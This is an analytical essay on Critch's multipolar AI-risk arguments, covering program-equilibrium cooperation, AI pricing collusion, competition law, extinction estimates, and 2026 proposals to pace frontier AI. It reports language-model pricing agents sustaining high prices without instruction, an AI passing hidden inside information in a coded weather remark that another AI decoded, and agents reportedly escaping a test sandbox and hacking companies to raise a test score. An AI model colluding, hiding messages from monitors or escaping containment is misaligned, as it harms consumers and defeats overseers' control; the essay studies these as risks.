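2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then one can prove both Ψ and the fact that Ψ has a proof, and together these give a proof of *C*.
3. A proof of *C* makes both programs cooperate, because their code tells them to act on it. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ means, so Ψ is true.
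4. The first three steps are a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The ordinary theorem places no limit on proof length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch had earlier proved a version for proofs of limited length, which requires the limit to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. Here the limit is *k* itself, so once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it.

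Two copies of CUPOD, by contrast, both defect. The four steps still hold with "defect" in place of "cooperate", because CUPOD is coded to defect when it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Each copy finds such a proof, although it would have cooperated if it had found none. With the two boards' payoffs, two DUPOCs get 2 each and two CUPODs get 1 each, even though CUPOD looks like the more cooperative program.

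The result still holds under some uncertainty. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is then at least 2*q* − 1, or 80% when *q* is 90%.

### From programs to boards

Mutual transparency can lead to cooperation or conflict, depending on the rules the parties already follow. Two companies may get along only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If inspectors then show each company how the other works, each may see that the other is ready to betray it, and that discovery may prompt the betrayal. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt DUPOC-like rules before revealing their inner workings. Institutions would need to do the same before using Drexler's inspection tools.

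The paper includes a template for human institutions called a cooperative affidavit. For the boards, it would work roughly as follows. Each board adopts a firm policy of keeping its meetings once it knows that its rivals will keep theirs. Representatives inspect one another's policies, staff and culture, then sign a statement that, given these records, all the companies will keep their meetings. Everyone reads the statement, concludes that the others will comply, and complies. The affidavit is circular and contains no penalties. If it works, it does so because the boards adopted their policies before anyone signed.

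However, a board can change its policy after a rival has read it, which DUPOC can't do. A bigger difficulty is that the companies in the Production Web run on huge, opaque sets of parameters. DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it would find no proof and defect against such a company. A company could hand the decision about board meetings to a small, simple program that controls the opaque system, but its rivals would then have to check that the opaque system couldn't bypass the program.

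The mathematics also has gaps. DUPOC cooperates with any opponent that reliably rewards cooperation it can easily verify, not just with its own copy, but Critch and colleagues leave open how much two practical versions could differ and still cooperate. They also conjecture but don't prove that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD. A program can finish in a fraction of a second if it checks the right proof first, though searching through every possible string of characters would take far too long.

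### Could aligned systems do this research themselves?

Vanessa Kosoy argued that if each AI system faithfully serves its owner, people can ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. She added that even systems that start out cooperating poorly would have a reason to rewrite themselves if they saw some chance that others would do the same. Carl Shulman likewise thought that smart, aligned systems could do the multi-agent research. He considered the earlier coordination problems among the humans developing AI more important.

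The boards' payoffs partly support Kosoy. Suppose a program that always defects is rewritten as a DUPOC. The change raises its payoff from 1 to 2 when it meets a DUPOC, lowers it from 3 to 2 when it meets a program that always cooperates, and makes no difference when it meets one that always defects. Switching therefore raises its average payoff whenever DUPOCs are more common than unconditional cooperators, and ruthless competition probably leaves few of the latter. But the gain depends on other programs being able to read the new code. A company can rewrite its own software without help, but it needs others to create a shared standard for verification.

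Critch calls it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who haven't studied the questions can't tell whether the answers are reasonable. He would rather build systems that fit into society from the start than build ones that don't and hope they reform themselves. This reply is stronger for social choice than for research on programs like DUPOC, because a simple proof-checking program can confirm that an AI system's improved version of DUPOC works, while nothing comparable can confirm that a voting rule gives the right people the right amount of say.

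Some bargaining failures also remain when the bargainers are more intelligent. Suppose one company would pay its rival to slow down. The benefit to the first company and the cost to its rival are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each company knows only its own figure. The first company has a reason to understate its benefit, and its rival has a reason to overstate its cost. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in such cases no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Here, even the best procedure completes a deal only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals and loses about 16% of the possible gains.

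Their theorem assumes perfectly rational bargainers, so negotiators can't escape it by being cleverer. They need some way to show each other their true figures, such as an inspector they both trust, and an aligned system could help design one. Christiano made a similar point in favour of his own field, saying that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. Rohin Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would do more good on alignment than on coordination, but he thought it mattered more which subject the researcher found interesting. Critch enthusiastically agreed about the importance of interest.

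### When pricing agents cooperate

If this research succeeds, the machines may cooperate in ways that harm people outside the deal. Pricing software already provides evidence of this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who found that in markets where the sellers' products differed somewhat, pricing agents built on large language models could reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

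Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, set a harder test, in which two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Each is constantly tempted to undercut the other, so economists expect prices to fall almost to cost. As a baseline, the researchers paired each of seven ordinary learning algorithms with every other and with itself, and ran each of the 28 resulting markets ten times for ten million rounds. Prices ended at the competitive level in 25 of the 28. The most striking exception was the market with two copies of an algorithm called UCB, where the price stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed).

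They then tried language-model agents, with results that depended heavily on the set-up:

| What each agent receives | What it produces | What happens when two such agents compete |
|---|---|---|
| The raw record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices | One price every round | They can keep prices well above the competitive level |
| A summary of past results and its own earlier notes | Every 25 rounds, a set of probabilities from which software draws prices | Prices move towards the competitive level |

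Bichler and his co-authors think a raw record makes it easy for two agents to settle into charging high prices. With a summary, an agent whose high price fails tends to shift towards lower ones. When they paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to sell just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Neither settled on a stable price, but both could keep their prices above cost. An authority that examined only an agent's instructions and underlying model could therefore miss what makes its prices high.

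There is evidence from real markets too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with just two competing firms. Profit margins rose where both firms used pricing software, but not where only one did. One would expect this if the software had learned to avoid competing with similar software, although the result doesn't show how.

Collusion between AI agents is fragile in some conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the impatient seller has more to gain by undercutting now. Its experiments use agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and vary how much of their rivals' past prices the agents can see.

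A simple calculation shows how patience, numbers and speed interact. Suppose *n* firms share a market equally at a high price. A firm that undercuts the others takes all the profit until they notice, after which a price war leaves it with nothing. If *δ* is the present value of a dollar received after that delay, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*n* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

For firms that discount the future at 10% a year, this allows at most 11 members if cheating takes a year to discover, and about 3,800 if it takes a day. Unequal patience makes collusion harder to sustain, but skilful bargainers may still manage it. If two firms have *δ* of 0.9 and 0.3, an equal split fails because the impatient firm will cheat unless it gets at least 70% of the profit. The patient firm needs only 10%, so collusion would hold if the impatient firm got 75% and the patient firm 25%.

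By the same arithmetic, AI systems that monitor each other and respond quickly could sustain a pact to keep humans in charge. But anyone can see a rival's price on its website, whereas a company may keep a cancelled board meeting secret for months. Automation therefore makes a cartel easier to police than a safety agreement, which fits Critch's prediction that companies will cooperate on simple aims first. The evidence for this prediction is still narrow, since Bichler and colleagues studied markets with two sellers whose agents set only prices, which is a different sort of problem from sharing a river among a thousand companies.

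### Competition law

Laws in most large economies forbid competitors from agreeing on prices or jointly restricting output. An agreement among boards to slow down would restrict output, whatever its purpose, so Critch is right to count these laws among the obstacles to a bargain. The laws are unlikely to be used against the automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, because their goods are so cheap, but a court might well use them to strike down the agreement that could restrain those companies.

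Silent cooperation may also be hard to catch under competition law, which mostly targets agreements. Two sellers whose software merely reacts to each other's prices may not have made one. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" partly because of its legal meaning. Monitoring the agents' messages wouldn't necessarily help. In an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, an AI system giving investment advice had unfavourable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. It remarked that clouds were appearing on the horizon. A human reader would have taken this as a comment about the weather, but a second AI system worked out the hidden warning.

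DUPOC would make the problem worse. The proof that two copies cooperate holds whatever "cooperate" means. It could mean keeping the board meetings or charging customers the monopoly price, and the programs wouldn't need a contract in either case. An affidavit signed by the companies would leave more evidence, and a competition authority would probably treat it as an agreement.

Legislators could exempt pacts that protect human control, or a regulator could impose the same rule on every company so that they don't need to agree among themselves. An exemption should require companies to publish the terms and keep prices out of the talks. Companies would still be tempted to present a cartel as a safety measure, because slower production also raises prices. A rule about hours of human review would be harder to misuse this way than a cap on output, since customers can at least ask whether the reviews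 take place. Competition law is probably the easiest of Critch's obstacles to remove, but removing it carelessly would let the pricing agents' owners coordinate prices legally.

### People with nothing to trade

A bargain that is fair to its parties can still be terrible for those who have no part in it. One critic of plans to rely on voluntary cooperation with advanced AI observed that voluntary cooperation has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things people can't, but this hasn't earned them a place in the human economy, and people have taken much of their forest. The critic expects humans to end up in the same position. In chess, for example, the best player in the world is a machine alone, not a machine with a human partner.

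Defenders of voluntary cooperation reply that, by the economic principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain even if machines are better at everything, if people specialise in whatever they are least bad at. They add that humans can still set up rules to protect themselves from involuntary dealings with machines, a protection people never set up for other species.

Comparative advantage shows that people would have something to sell, but not that they could live on the proceeds. Suppose a machine does a person's daily work in one second and costs $3.60 an hour to rent. Nobody would pay the person more than a tenth of a cent for the day. The same critic pointed out that humans make systematic mistakes about what is good for them, so a trade they accept freely may still harm them. An AI system would need to understand human values very well to reliably tell which trades were good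 for people, and relying on voluntary trade was supposed to avoid that requirement.

Fairness research doesn't automatically help. The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing gains fairly, gives each party the average amount it adds to the groups it could join. A party that adds nothing to any group receives nothing. By that measure, the three organisations that divide up the Earth in Critch's fastest story could have made a fair deal.

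Computational social choice offers more, because a vote doesn't have to depend on what the voter can contribute. In the earlier example, the five boards' median choice was 7 hours of human review. If four representatives of people living near the factories also get votes, and each wants 40 hours, the median rises to 30 under the same voting rule. Critch's research can improve the rule, but it gives the boards no reason to add these voters. People have the best chance of getting those votes while companies still need them as workers and customers.

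## Critch's regulatory and industrial proposals, and who would enforce them

By 2024, Critch had moved from studying bargaining between programs to running a healthcare start-up. He had come to believe that people would lose their place in the economy unless some large industries had a commercial reason to keep them alive. He also wanted governments to ban fully automated AI research and to require companies to keep people involved in production.

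### An 85% chance of extinction

Critch put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He gave 35% to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. He gave another 50% to what he calls industrial dehumanization. In that case, humanity keeps control of the first AGI systems but gradually automates enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The last humans then die of pollution, resource depletion, war or a mix of these.

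The two parts don't overlap. If humanity has a 65% chance of getting through the first danger, a further 50% risk of extinction means that it still dies out in about three-quarters of the futures where it gets through. Critch placed most of this second risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. Three years earlier, he had put the chance of cultures gradually giving up control this century at 10% or more.

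Critch gave reasons for these figures but no calculation. His forecast of when AGI would arrive drew on more than a decade of private forecasting practice, which he said he couldn't condense into a post, and he told readers they didn't need to share the forecast. The figures indicate his priorities and shouldn't be given much weight beyond that.

One commenter doubted that the slow catastrophe would have time to happen, because technology that can replace the whole economy can probably also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that extinction within the next decade would most likely come from losing control of AI, and said his 50% estimate was mainly about the years after that. His estimate therefore requires a long period in which AI is obedient and extremely capable, and nobody uses it to kill everyone.

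### Obedient to whom?

Critch distinguishes the machine economy, which includes mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, from the human economy, which includes healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and care of the environment. An obedient AI system will expand either one, depending on what its owner wants. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the decline of the human economy, and to gain power from that decline until they die too.

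Critch calls the underlying attitude "successionism", meaning the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists think humanity deserves to disappear, or regard AI systems as humanity's children. Others only want to reach a goal of their own and don't much care what happens afterwards. People with these different motives can still invest in the same factories.

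Critch's evidence is his conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, a surprising number of whom seemed comfortable with human extinction. He guesses that more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and perhaps as many as 10%. These are impressions rather than survey results, and someone who tells a colleague that humanity should make way for AI would not necessarily act on it.

A small minority would also have to get rich very fast. To go from 5% of the world's wealth to half of it in ten years, successionists would have to increase the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's by about 34% a year. If they started with 1%, the ratio would have to grow by about 58% a year. That is hard to believe when their opponents also own automated companies and can tax and regulate them. The argument is more plausible if most of the damage comes from ordinary shortsightedness, which is much more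 common than a wish to see humanity replaced. Critch includes shortsightedness in successionism, and compares it to the attitude of oil executives who do nothing about global warming.

Another commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. But they don't agree that it is coming or on which policies would prevent it. AI could help them agree on both, and a decline lasting many years would give them time to use it. This is a good reason to doubt the 50%, though voters and investors who agree about the danger may still disagree about who should bear the cost of avoiding it.

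### Laws and industries that keep people involved

Critch's ban on uncontrolled, fully automated AI research is aimed at the 35%. He wants regulation that is flexible about most uses of AI but rigidly forbids an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems without effective human control. The ban would stop this process before people could no longer follow it. A hospital could still use AI to schedule operations. But the hospital and an AI laboratory may run the same model on the same kind of chip, so an inspector would have to find out both which model was running and what it was doing.

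Laws requiring human involvement in industry would apply at a later stage, when management software starts to replace staff. Critch suggests accountability as one reason for them. If the law requires a named person to answer for each major purchase, a firm can't gain an advantage by removing that person, because its rivals must accept the same delay. Such a law would bind the boards in Critch's story to the agreement they failed to reach themselves. It would achieve little if the person had no time to study the purchase or no real power to refuse it.

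He also wants worldwide coordination to give permanent priority to industries that serve people. This would address the final stage of the Production Web, when machines and people compete for land and water. He doesn't specify the legal means. Governments could subsidise farms and hospitals, or reserve fixed amounts of farmland, fresh water and electricity for human use. Reserves would be more robust, since a subsidy has to rise whenever the machines can pay more.

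Critch thinks businesses are the part of the plan that others neglect most. A company that sells healthcare or food needs living customers, so it has a reason to lobby for policies that keep them alive and well. Regulatory capture normally means that an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Critch wants humanity to achieve it as a special interest group competing with machines. He also says that industries that serve humans must secure enough of the gains from AI over about five years for people to keep pace.

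Critch favours healthcare most, partly because it forces developers to work out what it means to look after people while respecting their consent. He also thinks it is less likely to alarm a rival country, because China would worry less about better American hospitals than about better American schools or entertainment, which could spread propaganda. He discloses a financial interest in healthcare, as his own company collects patients' records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

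A healthcare company's interests do not always match its patients'. It may lobby for higher prices, or for permission to replace nurses with machines. But unlike a steelmaker, which can replace its human customers with machines, it can't replace its patients.

TASRA, Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy, helps to explain why Critch wants several remedies at once. It classifies risks by accountability, based on whose actions caused the harm, whether they acted together and whether they acted deliberately. If a company knowingly lets its AI products cause pollution for the sake of profit, a court can punish it, and a regulator modelled on those for food and drugs could refuse to approve the product. Neither remedy does much about the Production Web, where responsibility is spread across so many firms that nobody is clearly at fault. Critch and Russell propose monitors of the algorithmic economy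 for this kind of risk.

### Slowing the research itself

Others besides Critch have proposed bans since 2024. The strictest recent proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades.

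Their draft would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, including research done entirely by humans. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to match a model that needs 10^24 today. Training a model as capable as one the draft now forbids would then fall below the level that requires approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer,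 the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own.

Critch's narrower ban would become harder to enforce if people could keep improving algorithms, because automated research would need less and less hardware and become easier to hide. A commenter on his proposals feared that within ten years such research might run on a home computer, so governments would have to police private machines. Another replied that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances.

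Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less in July 2026. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", requested American support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later rather than for a slowdown now. A company can therefore support such tools without giving anything up until somebody uses them.

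A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

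Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators would resemble the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and would be responsible for noticing if a company broke its commitments.

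His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law that would add a speed limit by requiring a company that trains a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

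The length of the wait limits how often one generation of models can help build the next, however fast the research becomes. A 90-day wait allows this about four times a year, a 60-day wait six times, and a 14-day wait up to 26 times. The limit depends on a clear definition of a new frontier model, because a company that improved its model a little every week might never produce one that counts as new.

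| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | Uncontrolled, fully automated AI research | Not specified, though he wants government regulation |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and research that makes general AI more capable | Ideally every country |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies under American law |

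Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's lead, but they consider the race itself the greater danger.

All of these proposals mainly address the first of Critch's two risks. Even the strictest would let companies keep using existing models, so it would not stop a Production Web if those models were already good enough to run a firm. A halt would give governments more time to pass laws about industry, but it would also give firms more time to automate with the models they already had.

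### Too early, or too convenient?

Some opponents think it is too soon to regulate AI that improves itself, because it doesn't exist yet. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported scepticism about Anthropic's warning that such AI might arrive soon. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying those dangers in weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also says that today's models can't build their successors without human help.

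But the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If governments wait for proof, the dangerous model will already exist, and they will have to control every computer that can run it. The objection that regulation is premature is therefore now much weaker against limits on automated research. It is more persuasive against laws requiring human involvement in industry, since nobody has yet shown which human decisions such laws would need to protect.

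Another objection is that large AI companies want rules because rules would hurt their smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small, customised models used by businesses cannot. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had earlier suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which set off the September debate, was "orchestrated".

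Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he welcomes regulation and agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he questions whether the industry should police itself. He also observes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, is winning.

The cost argument is strongest against audits and risk assessments, if lawmakers apply them to small developers, but it is weak against the waiting period, which would affect only companies that train new frontier models. The leading company might lose the most, because it would have to wait before using its best model to get further ahead. Exempting small models also has drawbacks, because safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and modify, and better algorithms will make small models more capable every year.

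Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticises Amodei for asking too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He does agree with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying that law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. Such liability would deter a careless laboratory, but it would do much less to stop a thousand firms that each take reasonable care from together exhausting a river.

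Anthropic's conduct is some evidence for Critch's view of competition. The company has adopted a much shorter wait than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. However, several AI companies have now publicly asked to be restrained, which the boards in Critch's story never do.

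Washington has done little so far. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". Companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen report that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### What power people would have left

A commenter asked Critch how humanity could maintain regulatory capture for long with "no economic, political, or military power by which to enforce it". Critch replied that it couldn't, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He sees healthcare as one place where people still have that power, because they are the final customers.

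This answer means his proposals can only preserve power that people already have. A hospital chain can lobby effectively while it is a large part of the economy, but it may not stay one. One objection in the same discussion was that machines scale up so easily that anything specific to humans will soon be tiny in comparison.

If human-serving industries made up 30% of the economy and grew by 3% a year while everything else grew by 30%, their share would fall to 4% after ten years and 0.4% after twenty. They would be bigger than today in absolute terms, but their lobbyists would face opponents backed by industries with nearly 250 times as much revenue.

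Critch answers that these industries must keep pace with machines. Food producers can hardly do so by selling more food, because people can't eat 30% more every year. Healthcare has more room to grow if it can extend people's lives, though probably not by 30% a year for decades. People would keep a larger share if they or their pension funds owned part of the machine economy. But their income would then depend on its growth, giving them a reason to oppose limits on it.

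People don't lose votes as their share of income shrinks, so an electorate that earns 0.4% of the world's income can still outvote the owners of the rest, as long as governments respect the result. Critch's plan therefore depends on the state at least as much as on the healthcare industry.

### A government that can do without its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep serving people they no longer needed. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive to their people. A government that needed skilled workers built schools, and one that needed a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even some autocracies invested in education and the rule of law for such reasons, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.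 Governments also need most people to obey the law and pay taxes without being forced to.

AI could remove each of these needs. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more automation. Current law also encourages them to automate, because an employer who hires a person has to deal with minimum wages, safety rules, income tax and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A government that required companies to keep people involved would be working against its own tax code unless it changed that too.

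This complicates the earlier suggestion that states could tax the machines. The tax would solve the problem of income but make the state more dependent on whoever owns the machines.

Oil states offer a rough comparison, since they too can finance themselves without taxing their people's work. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Saudi Arabia has no national elections and doesn't tax its citizens' salaries, yet it spends heavily on their health and education. Losing tax revenue from workers evidently doesn't make a government abandon its people right away, and strong institutions can survive the loss. But both countries still need human officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. A state that automated those jobs too would lose this restraint, which every oil state so far has had.

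The most developed reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would fight back. It faults Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the danger but omitting feedback that would restrain it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore set off strikes, mass movements or serious conflict long before machines had replaced most workers. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

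Opposition on this scale is likely, and the calls for regulation in 2026 may be an early sign of it, but it is not certain to succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it becomes less effective as machines become able to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about unions, and it also applies to a tax revolt once the state relies on other revenue. Resistance will be much more effective early on. It could also target the wrong things, for example by blocking useful medical software while the automation of mines and factories continues unnoticed.

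### Countries that relax the rules

In Critch's version of the Production Web with automated banks, governments do act, but countries with strict rules fall behind those that relax theirs. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers this competition between countries the hardest part of restraining AI. He is comparatively optimistic about rules within one country, because solving coordination problems between private companies is a basic function of the state. No equivalent authority exists above states, and he thinks one strong enough to coordinate them could itself be dangerous.

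Restraint by one country doesn't last long unless others join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", according to Olson and Schechner of the Wall Street Journal.

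Carlsmith nevertheless thinks people are too quick to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could race to build superintelligence, and the one that builds it first has a 50% chance of causing human extinction and a 50% chance of leading the world. If neither country rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what each of them wants. A country that expects its rival to wait may prefer to wait as well, even without a treaty forcing it to.

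Whether it does depends on how much it dislikes its rival. Give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your own country a value of 1, and a world led by the rival a value of *v*. Rushing alone is worth 0.5. If the shared outcome is halfway between the two countries' wishes, mutual restraint is worth

0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2,

which is greater than 0.5 whenever *v* is above about 0.11. A government should hold back if it considers a world led by its rival at least a ninth as good as one led by itself. Carlsmith warns that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since it will rush whatever the other does.

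Countries have less reason to hold back in the competition for automated industry than in the race to build superintelligence. A superpower that rushes to build superintelligence greatly raises the risk to its own people, whereas a small country that lets one more automated steelworks operate without human managers barely changes the risk to anyone and collects the tax. The small country will want to do this whether or not others hold back, so the prisoner's dilemma is the right comparison here.

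Countries with strict rules would need to make lax rules unprofitable. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, then use sanctions, and finally disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. Because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, export controls are a real threat to a country that wants to train new models, though less so to one that already has enough chips to run its factories.

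A coalition could also refuse to buy goods made without the required human involvement. Suppose an automated company makes a profit of *π* on each unit it sells, and obeying the rule would cost it *c* per unit on everything it makes. If the coalition buys a fraction *m* of its output, the company does better to obey as long as

*c* < *mπ*.

If the coalition buys 60% of a company's output, it can impose a rule that costs the company up to 60% of its profit. The company would escape most of this pressure if it could supply the coalition from one compliant factory and run the others as it liked.

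In the Production Web, automated companies sell a growing share of their output to each other, including in countries outside the coalition, so *m* falls. Once the coalition buys only a tenth of the output, the same threat can enforce only a rule that costs less than a tenth of the profit. A requirement for human managers that these companies could afford today may therefore be impossible to impose later.

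## Whether oversight can keep pace with automated production

A country that requires human managers still has to check what their companies are doing, and an automated company can do a lot before anyone checks. The problem can be put as a ratio between the speed of the companies and the speed of the institutions that watch them:

*R* = *n* × *T*.

Here *n* is the number of consequential decisions that automated organisations make per day, and *T* is the number of days an institution needs to notice a problem, understand it and act. *R* is therefore the number of decisions they make before anyone stops them. If a company makes ten such decisions a day and its regulator needs a year to respond, *R* is 3,650. At ten decisions a minute, *R* is more than five million.

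Deciding what counts as consequential takes judgement, since a million trades that cancel out matter less than one purchase of a city's water supply. Delay also does much more harm when growth compounds. In Critch's fastest story, each factory builds five more a day. If none runs out of materials, one factory becomes 216 after three days and about 60 million after ten.

Making a rule usually takes far longer than enforcing it. A legislature may argue about a speed limit for months, but a camera can catch a speeding car in a fraction of a second. The European Union's AI Act shows how slow rule-making can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led to major last-minute revisions. The duties for high-risk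 systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

China has been quicker. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe how Chinese officials soon turned their 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers know exactly what they have to do, but Hadfield and Clark say the tests' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

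Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate before they know which rules they will need. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. These measures would help governments respond faster once a danger became clear, mostly at taxpayers' expense, but governments would still have to judge when it had become clear.

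### How small errors accumulate

Critch's warning against rounding 0.9999 up to 1 also illustrates the danger of speed. If each decision a system makes is 99.99% faithful to its owner's wishes and the errors compound, fidelity falls to 99% after 100 decisions, 37% after 10,000 and almost zero after a million. Critch did not offer this as a model of a real company.

The arithmetic holds only if each error builds on earlier ones, all the errors push the same way, and nobody corrects them. If each error were equally likely to push in either direction, 10,000 of them would typically shift a company's course by about 1%, instead of reducing its fidelity by 63%. Competition makes errors more likely to push the same way, because companies will tend to keep the ones that save them time or money.

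Correction changes the result even more. Let *f* be the fidelity of each decision, and suppose that after every *m* decisions reviewers remove a fraction *c* of the accumulated error. Fidelity then settles into a cycle, and its lowest point, just before each review, is

*c f*^*m* / (1 − (1 − *c*) *f*^*m*).

| Decisions between reviews | Lowest fidelity if reviewers fix every error | Lowest fidelity if they fix half the accumulated error |
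|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

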